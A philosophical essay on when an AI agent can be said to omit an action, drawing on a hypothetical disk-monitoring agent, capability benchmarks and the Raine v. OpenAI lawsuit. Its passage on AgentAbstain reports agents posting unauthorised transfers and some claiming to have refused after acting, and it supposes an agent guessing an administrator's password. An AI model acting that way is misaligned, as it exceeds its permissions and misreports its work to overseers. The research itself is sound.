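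A more serious limitation is that the result depends on p's place in the system and not on what p is like. A coffee machine connected in place of the model "could" also send the alert, because the right text on its output line would have the same effect. The test therefore measures something closer to opportunity than to ability. On night (d), it gives the answer yes whether or not the model can read a log.

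McCarthy and Hayes deal with this by moving the cut further inside. If we replace the movements of a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of movements would take him over it. If we replace the nerve signals to his muscles, he cannot jump over it, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learnt. If we replace only the decisions of an imagined "organ of will", he cannot dial the President's private phone number, because he does not know it. Night (b) is similar, because the model is not given the messaging tool's name. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that one should not look for a single best notion of "can". It is also unclear where to make the innermost cut in a trained network. We need an account of competence like that of Harding and Sharadin, who ascribe capabilities to models without assuming that models are agents.

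### What would count as a machine's choice

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes a basic kind of choice that a deterministic machine can make. The machine works out what would result from each of two actions, then does the first if it prefers that action's result and the second otherwise. A chess program that looks ahead makes choices in this sense, but a noughts-and-crosses program that finds every move in a table does not, even if it plays the same moves as one that looks ahead. Whether something chooses therefore depends on its internal structure as well as its behaviour. McCarthy had already written in the earlier essay that rather simple computer systems can represent "I can, but I won't" and behave accordingly.

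Here McCarthy and Keshet disagree. Keshet says that selecting the candidate with the best score is not deliberation, while McCarthy regards comparing consequences and acting on the result as the most basic feature of human free will.

Suppose the monitoring agent writes that it could message the engineer, but that the failed disk has a backup and can wait for the morning report. If this text reflects how the agent came to stay silent, McCarthy would call the silence a choice. But it might not, since a model's explanation can have little to do with how the model produced its output. On nights (d), (e) and (f), the agent reported that all was well. Those reports give no evidence of a choice, even by McCarthy's standard, so if the silences were omissions, they were more like forgetting.

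None of these replies shows that an AI system can be responsible. McCarthy sets credit and blame aside in his earlier essay. In the later one, he says that praise and blame require more structure than choice, and that he does not know whether all praise or blame for robots is artificial. One can therefore hold that the agent was competent to send the message, that it could have sent it, and that blaming it would make no sense. This position seems more defensible than the view that AI systems cannot omit at all.

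### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed a *Complaint* (2025) in the San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT "neither terminated the session nor initiated any emergency protocol", although it had acknowledged a suicide attempt (quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit*, 2025).

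Other allegations concern the means available. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the Raines say that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that no safety mechanism ended the conversation or notified his parents. They also accuse OpenAI of removing safety protocols before it launched the model Adam used, according to the article *Raine v. OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. These protocols had automatically ended conversations when a monitoring system detected suicidal thoughts or plans.

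OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the company was also working to make it easier for people to reach emergency services, experts and close contacts. In a statement reproduced in CafeMom's *Parent Sue OpenAI After Teen Son Dies by Suicide*, the company said that ChatGPT's safeguards include directing people to crisis helplines, and that they work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones.

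The Raines have since filed a *First Amended Complaint*. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a different suit against OpenAI, over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge was ruling on whether that suit could proceed alongside a related one in state court, not on the Raines' allegations or on who had failed to act.

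The acts in dispute require different means. Referring someone to a helpline and declining to discuss a subject both take only text, so ChatGPT had the means to do either. If it fails to refer someone to a helpline in a long conversation, it has failed to use a means it had, much as in version (d).

Ending a session also requires software that can close the conversation. If OpenAI had removed the protocols that did this without replacing them, the model could not have closed the conversation by writing text. Contacting a parent or an emergency service would have required contact details and a way to send a message. OpenAI's plan to make such people easier to reach suggests, but does not prove, that the product had no direct way to contact them.

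If the allegations are true, the sentence about ChatGPT not ending the session probably describes OpenAI's failure to give it a way to do so. OpenAI would meet the ability and opportunity conditions for that omission, since it once had such protocols and its moderation system was still flagging messages. Removing the protocols would also have been an action, like releasing the sharks in Planted Sharks, and OpenAI could hardly use the resulting inability as an excuse.

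The sceptical view fits this lawsuit well, because the Raines are suing a company and people, and none of their claims requires ChatGPT to be an agent. They also wrote a sentence with ChatGPT as its subject and still sued the company that made it, so this way of speaking need not shift blame in the way Timaite and Castelle fear.

But the sceptic still has to distinguish a missing means from an unused one to say what the people omitted. If ChatGPT had no way to end a session, the sceptic should look at the product's design. If it had a way and did not use it, the fault may lie in how the company trained or tested the model, or in the lack of a backup. In the case of the monitoring agent, somebody omitted to connect a tool on night (a). On night (f), the staff had connected everything, and the agent had sent the alert in nearly every test. The sceptic can say that the staff omitted to install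 a second alarm that did not depend on the model. If nobody could reasonably have expected them to install one, the sceptic may have to accept that nobody omitted anything, even though the engineer slept through the failure.

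## Abilities that vary with prompt, scaffolding and repeated tries

The messaging tool worked on nights (d) and (e), but in (d) the agent's success depended on the wording of the prompt, and in (e) the agent succeeded in only three of ten repetitions. If an omission requires ability, we have to decide whether success under other conditions shows that the agent could have sent the message that night, and how often it must succeed to count as able. Recent tests of AI systems help with both questions because they show how much results can change while the model stays the same.

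### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games published by ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests for AI. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best scores for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, were 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the scaffolding that runs the test) and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

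The two harnesses differ in what the model can keep. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing its models' context. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that become too long, so that the model can still use its earlier work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem in July, using the older model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the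 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own comparison also supports this result.

ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
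|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness, although low effort did worse than none, and it made hardly any difference with the Provider Adapter. A tester who had only the standard harness might have concluded that Astra's results depended mostly on reasoning effort, when they depended mostly on whether it retained its earlier reasoning.

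The scores compare the number of moves a model makes with the number people make. They are not percentages of games solved, so part of the gap may come from games that Astra finished with both harnesses but less efficiently with one. To ask whether the first run "could have" done better, suppose Astra completed some level only with the Provider Adapter.

On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a model is able to do a task if it succeeds under some background conditions. The trained network was the same in both runs, so on their analysis the model was able to complete the level. The evidence for this is good, because the Provider Adapter gave no hints about the rules and only preserved the results of Astra's own work.

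It is less clear that Astra could have completed the level with the standard harness. According to ARC Prize, that harness provides all the information a player needs and leaves the model to decide what to write down, so better notes might have been enough. The model wrote the notes itself, so poor notes don't excuse the failure if we hold fixed only what came from outside the system. But neither this nor the score of 99.9% shows that the model was able to write better ones. Testing that would require repeating the level many times with the standard harness and recording how often, if ever, the model's notes led to a solution.

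ARC Prize also tested Astra with a third harness that let it write and run code, and attributes those results to the model and its tools together. One could equally attribute the 99.9% to the model and its memory features together. If the agent is the whole system, then two different agents played the games, and only one could complete the level.

### Prompt wording and the scoring of answers

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that a model's score can depend heavily on the prompt's format, even when the task stays the same. Later work suggests that part of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers.

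Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks in *Flaw or Artifact?*, with 12 prompt wordings for each. They scored most of the answers in two ways. The older methods compare the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, or search its answer for text in a fixed form. The other approach has a second model judge whether the answer means the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test unrelated to ARC-AGI-3, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the older method, depending on the wording. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under that method and half a point with the second model as judge. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from correct answers that were marked wrong under the older method.

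An investigator could make a similar mistake with the monitoring agent. A script that counts only alerts in a certain format would record no alert on nights when the agent sent one in another format, and the agent would seem less able than it was.

However, a stable average can hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues also asked people to check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answer was either right under all 12 wordings or wrong under all 12. This share ranged from 52% for a set of difficult science questions to 88% for a set of short factual ones. For the other 27%, at least one wording changed whether the answer was right. Random sampling does not explain these changes, because the models always chose the most likely token. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence of stability, which is reasonable for comparing models.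 But the 27% matters more to the engineer who slept through the disk failure, because the engineer cares about one log.

There may be no single prompt that shows what a model can do. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) used 58 similar prompts and 1.7 million queries to have a model rate the quality of 2,780 research articles. No single prompt was best, and averaging the ratings from several equivalent wordings gave better results. In such a case, the ability to give a good rating seems to belong more to the whole procedure than to the model under any one prompt.

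A new prompt can also add information. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a coding benchmark in which some hidden tests checked for requirements missing from the instructions. In one task, the test required a program to list an application as "Sample", but the instructions led the models to write "Sample.app". No system had solved the task before the repair added the rule to the instructions. Afterward, all five systems that tried it succeeded. They could surely have removed ".app" before the repair, but they had no way to know that the test required it.

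It therefore matters why the other prompt works in version (d). If it only rephrases the instructions, the model already had everything it needed and used it badly. If it explains what an unfamiliar error code means, the operators left out a fact the job required, so the case for calling the silence the agent's omission is much weaker.

### How much scaffolding changes

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require skills such as browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting in a single loop, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made a complete plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with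 its best scaffold than with its worst, excluding runs affected by a software fault. The difference was 14 points if those runs count as failures.

On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the two weaker models from the same company did. This went against Starace's prediction, made before collecting any data, that scaffolding would matter less for stronger models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, however, the scaffolds differed by only 4 to 6 points. The single-loop scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so some of the 28 points may be the effect of a better tool.

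Other studies have found both larger and smaller effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), reported scores for the older model GPT-4o on a coding benchmark range from 23.2% to 38.8%, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Starace's results for Opus 4.7 suggest that scaffolding still matters for newer models, despite this narrower range.

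In contrast, Dan and colleagues tested three models on 642 coding tasks with three scaffolds and found gaps between the best and worst scaffold of 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points across the models. *BankerToolBench* (2026) similarly found that the choice between three scaffolds had a fairly modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work but a substantial effect on how long it took. For an agent that has to raise an alert within five minutes, a slow scaffold could be as bad as one that produces errors.

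Small tests can exaggerate these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average score on 15 tasks by 0.267, equivalent to four tasks. But the chance variation from using single trials was 0.133, or two tasks, so much of the difference could be luck.

The results may vary because a scaffold matters most when it withholds something the task needs. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discards reasoning that the games require, whereas the coding scaffolds all give the model a workable way to read files, edit them and run tests. If this explanation is right, we cannot say in general how much scaffolding contributes to what a model can do.

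A scaffold whose average effect is close to zero may still make a difference to a particular task. Dan and colleagues attribute 32% of the variance in their results to the task, 2.7% to the model, 0.3% to the scaffold and 65% to variation between runs of a task. But they counted only one attempt at each task for each combination of model and scaffold, and they did not separate out the effects of scaffolds that help with some tasks and hinder others. The 65% therefore probably includes these effects as well as luck.

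Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate these effects, mainly using about 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks. They estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. A new scaffold can therefore change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. If the vendor replaced the monitoring agent's scaffold, the agent might miss some failures it used to catch and catch others it used to miss, even if its average stayed the same.

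They also measure how well a test ranks the things it compares:

reliability = σ²ₒ / (σ²ₒ + σ²ₑ)

Here σ²ₒ is the variance due to lasting differences between the things compared, and σ²ₑ is the variance from everything else that could change their order. For models combined with particular scaffolds, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For the models alone, it was between 0.15 and 0.84, and adding any number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. So current tests rank complete systems much more reliably than they rank the models inside them. This helps with omissions, since it was a complete system that failed to send the alert. But Hardy and colleagues find that absolute scores are less reliable than rankings, and a ranking does not show whether even the best system could have sent the alert.

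### Why a non-zero chance is not enough

Suppose now that the conditions are fixed, including the prompt and the scaffolding, and only the random choice of tokens varies. A language model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the scaffolding usually converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a positive number that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. Because e to any power is greater than zero, every token has some chance of selection, and so does every sequence of tokens, including a perfectly written alert on a night when the model has misread the log. Some settings prevent this by always choosing the most likely token or excluding unlikely ones. With ordinary sampling, though, requiring only a non-zero chance rules out almost nothing, as with Kratzer's definition of "can".

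Harding and Sharadin show why this is too weak with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random from its vocabulary, with every token equally likely. UNIFORM might produce any text that a language model writes. But if its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the chance that its output starts with a particular 20-token alert is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. They conclude that UNIFORM has very few abilities, even when it happens to get something right.

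Harding and Sharadin accept that in one sense of "can", a model can do whatever it has just done, but they think this is the wrong sense for evaluating models. Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability leads to a similar conclusion. If UNIFORM happened to produce the alert, it had the simple ability to do so, like someone who rolls a six, but not the intentional ability, because nothing about the model made the alert more likely than any other text of the same length.

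Even if software has no intentions, investigators can test for the control that Mele's stronger notion requires. Two agents might each send an alert in three of ten repetitions of the night when a disk failed. When the investigators repeat a night when every disk was healthy, one agent might send no alerts while the other again sends three in ten. The second agent is like the die, because its chance of sending an alert does not depend on whether a disk has failed. The first has some control, although that control is unreliable. Repeating only the night of the failure, as the operators did in version (e), cannot distinguish between the two agents.

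### How often a system must succeed

If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

- P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- P(success in all k tries) = pᵏ

If a tester counts one success in 100 tries as proof of ability, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of passing. If the tester instead requires eight successes in a row, even a model that succeeds 90% of the time has only about a 43% chance of passing.

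Researchers have used standards across this whole range. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) asked each question 100 times with each prompt and reported separate results for three standards, which required the model to answer correctly every time, at least 90 times, or at least 51 times. It contrasts these with PASS@100, a common measure that counts a question as solved if at least one of 100 answers is right. An agent that sends the alert 30% of the time would almost certainly pass under PASS@100 and fail under the other three standards.

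METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, makes the required success rate part of its main measure. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. To see how much the rate matters, imagine a model whose chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is:

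p(t) = 1 / (1 + t/60)

The model's 50% horizon is 60 minutes, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and its 99% horizon is about 36 seconds. It has a 67% chance of completing a half-hour task, so it can do such a task by the 50% standard but not by the 80% standard. Starace notes that METR treats its published horizons as lower bounds, because a better search for effective prompts and tools can make a very large difference.

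The philosopher Romy Jaster argues that someone is able to do something if she succeeds in a sufficient share of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. What counts as sufficient can vary with the context. This seems right, since a 40% success rate is clearly enough for a basketball player to count as able to make long shots, but not for a pharmacist to count as able to fill prescriptions.

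On Jaster's account, what the agent in version (e) is able to do depends on how one describes the act. If a tool call can stand in for an intention, the agent intended to send a message in three of the ten runs and succeeded in all three, so it is able to send messages. But if it tried to read the log in every run, it succeeded in only three of ten, so it is probably not able to read that log. Both conclusions seem correct. The agent is weak at noticing the failure, so better messaging software would not have helped.

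The threshold also depends on the reason for asking. Harding and Sharadin point out that a harmful capability, such as writing hate speech, may be a cause for concern even if only one situation brings it out. Someone who relies on an agent to report disk failures needs it to succeed nearly every time. The higher standard seems better for omissions, and it fits Clarke's view of the forgotten milk, which relies on how rarely the man forgets. The agent in version (f) meets that standard, but the one in version (e) does not.

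A high threshold has an uncomfortable result, though, because the less reliable an agent is, the fewer omissions it can commit. If an agent misses one alert in 50, the miss counts as an omission, but if it misses 35 in 50, the misses only show that it lacks the ability. But we treat people in much the same way. When a beginner fails to play the difficult passage in a nocturne, we don't say she omitted to play it, and if the performance was important, we blame whoever booked her.

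Ten repetitions may also be too few to show whether an agent meets a threshold. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of such tests. With a true rate of 80%, this would happen in fewer than one in a thousand tests. The operators can therefore be confident that the true rate of the agent in version (e) is below 80%, but not that it is below 50%.

Troquard (2021), in *Tracking and managing deemed abilities*, offers a logic for judging ability from a running record. Once an ability is confirmed, the agent counts as able until the ability is disconfirmed, and then counts as unable until it is confirmed again. Troquard leaves it to the user to decide what confirms or disconfirms an ability. If a single success confirms it and a single failure disconfirms it, the agent in version (e) keeps gaining and losing the ability, and the verdict depends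 only on the latest run. Basing confirmation on a rate over many runs would be more sensible.

Troquard also allows an omission to count as a disconfirmation. This is a problem if an omission requires ability. If the agent's silence on a given night shows that it was unable to send the message, then it did not omit to send it, and there was no omission to count as evidence. The fact that the message wasn't sent can still be evidence of inability, but we have to decide whether the agent was able to send it before we can call this an omission.

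### Why version (d) differs from version (e)

The formulas assume that tries are independent, which is reasonable for version (e) but misleading for version (d). Suppose that half of all reasonable prompts always work and the other half never do. The average success rate is 50%, and with p = 0.5 the formula gives a better than 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten tries. But if the operators have chosen a prompt that never works, the agent will fail every time, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions it applies to.

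A complete claim about what a system could have done therefore needs both a set of conditions B and a threshold θ:

the system could have done it ↔ P(success | B) ≥ θ

People who disagree about version (d) usually disagree about B, and people who disagree about version (e) usually disagree about θ.

If an omission requires ability and opportunity, the verdict on version (d) should depend on the range of prompts with which the model succeeds. Suppose that investigators write 20 prompts that the operators might reasonably have used, all containing the same information. If the model reads the log correctly with 19 of them, it resembles Margot, who can memorise cards to any music. The misreading then looks like a lapse by a competent agent, which plausibly omitted to send the message. If only one prompt works, the model is more like Marvin, who needs one particular song, and it probably lacked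 the ability that the job required. In version (e), the agent seems to have lacked the ability to detect this failure by von Wright's test of success on most occasions, so it did not forbear to report it. The agent also seems to fail Clarke's requirement that it had the power to form the intention, since no such intention appears in most repetitions, but this result is less certain.

If an unmet expectation is enough for an omission, the agent omitted to send the message in both versions, because the operators had told it to do so. Success rates matter only if they are part of the expectation. If the contract promises alerts for 95% of disk failures, one missed alert does not breach it, so the agent omitted nothing under the contract on night (d) or night (e). It still omitted the alert on both nights under the operators' instruction, which allows no exceptions.

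Those who think "could have" depends on what is held fixed would ask for B and θ before answering. In version (d), the answer again depends on whether the operators' prompt is fixed. In version (e), the rate is about 30% with the log, prompt and settings fixed, so the agent could have sent the message if θ is 20% but not if it is 50%.

On the view that AI systems cannot omit, the agent omitted nothing in either version, and any omission depends on what people could have done about its failure rate. In version (e), the operators could have had the software run the model several times each night and send an alert if any run reported a failure. If the runs are independent, five would catch this failure about 83% of the time and ten about 97%. There would also be more false alarms: if a single run raises one on 1% of healthy nights, ten runs would raise at least one on nearly 10% of them. In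 version (d), repeating the run would not help, because every run would use the same bad prompt. The operators would have had to try other wordings on old logs before relying on the agent, and the omission was theirs if they never did.

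## When a tool or a chance to act is missing

On night (a), nobody had connected a messaging tool, so a better prompt or more repetitions would not have helped. An agent can also lack the chance to act for other reasons. A tool may be connected but absent from the list the model receives, as in version (b), or it may return an error, as in version (c). The operators may withhold permission to use it. The run may also reach its time or token limit before the agent sends anything.

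McCarthy and Hayes's substitution test, which replaces the model's output with any chosen text, is useful in each case. If no text would have sent the message, the agent lacked the opportunity to send it, however competent the model was.

| What went wrong | Would any output have sent the message? |
|---|---|
| Nobody connected the tool | No, unless another tool offers a way round |
| The tool is missing from the model's list | Yes, if the scaffolding runs calls to unlisted tools |
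| The tool returns an error | Yes, if a retry or a renewed key would work; otherwise no |
| The operators withhold permission | Yes, if the rule is only an instruction; no, if software enforces it |
| Time or tokens run out | No at the last step, but perhaps yes from the start of the run |

An error is weak evidence that the opportunity was missing. A busy server may refuse one call and accept the next a minute later, whereas an expired key will fail every time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that a tool's response can also be missing, delayed or inconsistent with the real state of the system. The engineer's phone might ring even though the agent received an error, in which case nothing was left undone. Or the agent might receive a confirmation for a message that never left the server. If it then reported success, the report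 would be false but not invented.

Running out of context causes a different problem from running out of tokens. When a log is too long for the context window, some scaffolding drops the oldest lines, which may include the disk error. An alert would still go through if the model wrote one, but the model no longer has the information that calls for it. The substitution test ignores what the model knew, so it counts the model as having had the opportunity, both here and in version (b), where the model never learnt the tool's name.

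### Whether a forbidden act is one the agent could not do

People often say "I can't" about things that a rule forbids. A receptionist who says she can't give out a guest's room number could read it aloud at any moment. A rule does not remove the opportunity to act because, according to von Wright's chapter on norms in the Gifford Archives, a norm applies only when that opportunity exists. For example, a rule against opening a window applies only while the window is closed. Von Wright also holds that one can define "must not" in terms of "ought", so to forbid an act is to order someone to forbear it. Since an agent can forbear only what it can do, an agent with no messaging tool neither obeys nor breaks a rule against sending messages at night.

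Even if "could have" depends on what is held fixed, holding the rules fixed is a poor way to describe what happened on a particular occasion, because it implies that nobody who broke a rule could have broken it.

Suppose the prompt tells the monitoring agent never to contact staff after midnight, and a disk fails at two in the morning. A call to the tool would have gone through, so the agent could have sent the message. If it stayed silent because of the rule, it omitted to send the message for a good reason, much as Smith had a good reason to stay by his telephone. If instead a gateway between the agent and the messaging service blocks every call after midnight, no output would have sent the message, so the agent lacked the opportunity.

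Agents sometimes ignore a restriction, which shows that it was only an instruction and did not prevent them from acting. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognise when they should not act. In simulated environments, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 posted unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

A system can also require a person's approval before a message goes out, in which case the agent can ask for approval but cannot guarantee it. If someone on duty would have approved the message, asking would have led to it being sent, so by the substitution test the agent could have sent it. The agent could not have sent it if the sleeping engineer was the only person who could approve messages.

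### Knowing which action would work

A stranger at a locked safe can turn the dial, and some sequence of turns will open it. By the substitution test, he can open the safe, but he cannot open it at will because he does not know the combination. Moore (1985) used this example in *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* to criticise planning programs, most of which assumed that an agent can achieve a goal whenever it is physically able to perform some action that would achieve it. Moore argued that the agent must also know which action that is.

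Moore describes knowledge in terms of possible worlds. Let K be the set of worlds compatible with everything the stranger knows. The combination is 12-47-80 in one of these worlds and 33-05-61 in another. Two claims about him are easy to confuse:

- ∀w ∈ K ∃x: x opens the safe in w (he knows that some combination opens it)
- ∃x ∀w ∈ K: x opens the safe in w (there is a combination that he knows opens it)

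The first claim is true of anyone who knows how safes work, while the second is true only of someone who knows the combination. Moore builds the second into his definition of "can". In the simplest case, an agent a can achieve a goal P by an action described as ACT if:

∃x KNOW(a, x = ACT ∧ RES(DO(a, ACT), P))

RES(DO(a, ACT), P) means that P would be true as a result of a's doing ACT. For the safe, ACT is "dial the combination", and x must be a description the agent can carry out directly, such as a particular series of numbers. Someone who has never learnt the numbers cannot carry out "dial the combination" directly.

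This condition alone would be too strict, because people often start a task without knowing every step. If the combination is on a slip of paper in the stranger's pocket, he can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling. Moore therefore also counts an agent as able if he knows what to do first and knows that, after doing it, he will be able to do the rest. Likewise, someone who does not know a pharmacy's telephone number can still call it if there is a telephone book in the room.

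The stranger also knows a plan that is certain to work, which is to try every combination in turn. At ten seconds each, a million combinations would take nearly four months, but 20 would take less than four minutes, and it would then be fair to say that he could open the safe. How much an agent needs to know therefore depends partly on how much time it has to experiment.

Logics of strategy face the same problem. In Alternating-time Temporal Logic, which computer scientists use to reason about several interacting agents, an agent is able to bring something about if it has a winning strategy, meaning one that would ensure the result. Troquard notes that these judgements come from a model of what the system's designer knows in advance. An agent inside the system may know much less. In a logic that allows for this, a winning strategy should also prescribe the same action in any two situations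 the agent cannot tell apart. If the combination is 12-47-80, the stranger has a winning strategy in the first sense, which is to dial that number. In the stricter sense, his only winning strategy is to try every combination.

Version (b) fits this pattern closely. The messaging tool works, and we can suppose that the scaffolding would have run a correct call to it. The model might infer that a messaging tool exists, because the operators' prompt says to message the engineer. But it does not know the tool's name or the details it expects. At best, it knows that some call would work without knowing which. The agent therefore could not have sent the message on Moore's definition, although it could have on the substitution test.

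The answer changes if the agent had its own equivalent of the slip of paper, such as a command that lists every connected tool and is mentioned in the prompt. The agent could then have looked up the messaging tool and used it. A few guesses might also have been enough if the tool had an obvious name and the scaffolding returned a helpful error after each wrong guess. An investigator should therefore find out what the model could have discovered that night as well as what was on its list.

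Moore's theory makes one unrealistic assumption, that agents draw every valid conclusion from what they know, which he compares to ignoring friction in physics. In version (d), such an agent would have recognised the failure from the disk error in the log, but the real model misread the error. A missing tool name and a misread log can both leave a model unaware of what it should do. However, adding the name to the list would have fixed version (b), while the model in version (d) already had the log. This is a good reason to treat the ignorance in version (b) as a missing opportunity and the misreading in version (d) as a question about competence.

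### Capabilities and affordances

People who evaluate AI systems for safety draw a similar line in different terms. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), separate what a system is capable of from its "available affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities that its environment offers for influencing the world. Internet access is one example. In the words of Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, affordances define which capabilities a system "has the opportunity to express". The framework has three sets of capabilities, each of which Sharkey and colleagues illustrate with an example:

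- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any hypothetical affordances. A chatbot saved in cold storage still has the absolute capability to hold a conversation.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A system with no internet access is not contextually capable of browsing the web.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do after obtaining further affordances from where it is. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can reach that capability if it can browse to an online calculator.

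On night (a), a competent monitoring agent has the absolute capability to alert the engineer but not the contextual one. On night (c), sending the message is a reachable capability if the agent can renew the expired key. The renewable key is like the ladder in Clarke's light-bulb example.

The framework is less helpful for version (b), because its definition of a contextual capability does not mention knowledge. Read literally, the definition implies that the agent had the capability to send the message, since the tool was connected and some output would have used it. That makes sense for an auditor who is worried about dangerous behaviour and has to allow for lucky guesses, but it is too broad for deciding whether an agent omitted to do something.

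Reachable capabilities also include more than we would want to count when attributing an omission. If the agent could have guessed an administrator's password and sent the alert from that account, sending the alert was within its reachable capabilities. The reasoning about forbidden acts implies that the agent could have sent the alert this way but had an excellent reason not to.

Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and scaffolding as parameters of the AI system, because these strongly influence what it can do, but they also list scaffolding among the things that determine its affordances. The incomplete tool list in version (b) could therefore be classified either way. This is the same difficulty about where the agent ends. An auditor can usually leave that question open, because the framework calls for closer auditing when either capabilities or affordances increase, but it is harder to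 leave open when an investigator has to decide whether an agent omitted something.

### What models do when a tool is missing

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use, includes tasks that need a function the model does not have. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, instructs a second model to judge the answers. An agent passes if it says the tool is missing, finds a valid workaround, declines with an explanation, or completes what it can and explains the rest. It fails if it pretends to call a tool that does not exist, uses an irrelevant one, or gives no explanation. None of the passing answers requires the missing tool, so the judge marks agents only on what they could have done.

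Earlier models often failed to notice when a task was impossible. According to Liu and colleagues, leading models scored only 37 to 45% at recognising unsolvable tasks on ToolBeHonest, a 2024 benchmark. AgentAbstain, a more demanding successor, tests agents in simulated environments on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. In the other, a single change, such as the removal or failure of a necessary tool, means that it should decline or ask for clarification. An agent that always refuses or always acts gets half of the tasks right but scores zero on pairs.

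Across 17 models, agents got both tasks right in 67% of the pairs with a missing tool, the highest result for any of the eight kinds of change. The average for pairs with a failing tool was about 56%. Liu and colleagues also report how often a model correctly declined when it had completed the matching task with working tools. This measure suits our purposes better because it excludes tasks that were too hard for the model anyway.

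| Model | Declined when a tool was missing | Declined when a tool failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 81.0% |

Noticing that a tool is missing and noticing that one is broken seem to be partly separate skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro was perfect at the first and mediocre at the second, while GPT-4o was much better at the second. But each kind of change has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so small differences are weak evidence.

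To pass, an agent has to say that it is declining. Across tasks where agents should have held back, they held back and said so in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8% they took no harmful action but did not say that anything was wrong. In 19.7% they went ahead, and in the remaining 2.6% they went ahead and then claimed to have refused. A monitoring agent that finds no messaging tool and stops without saying anything would belong in the 17.8% group. Its actions cause no harm, but the engineer still learns nothing.

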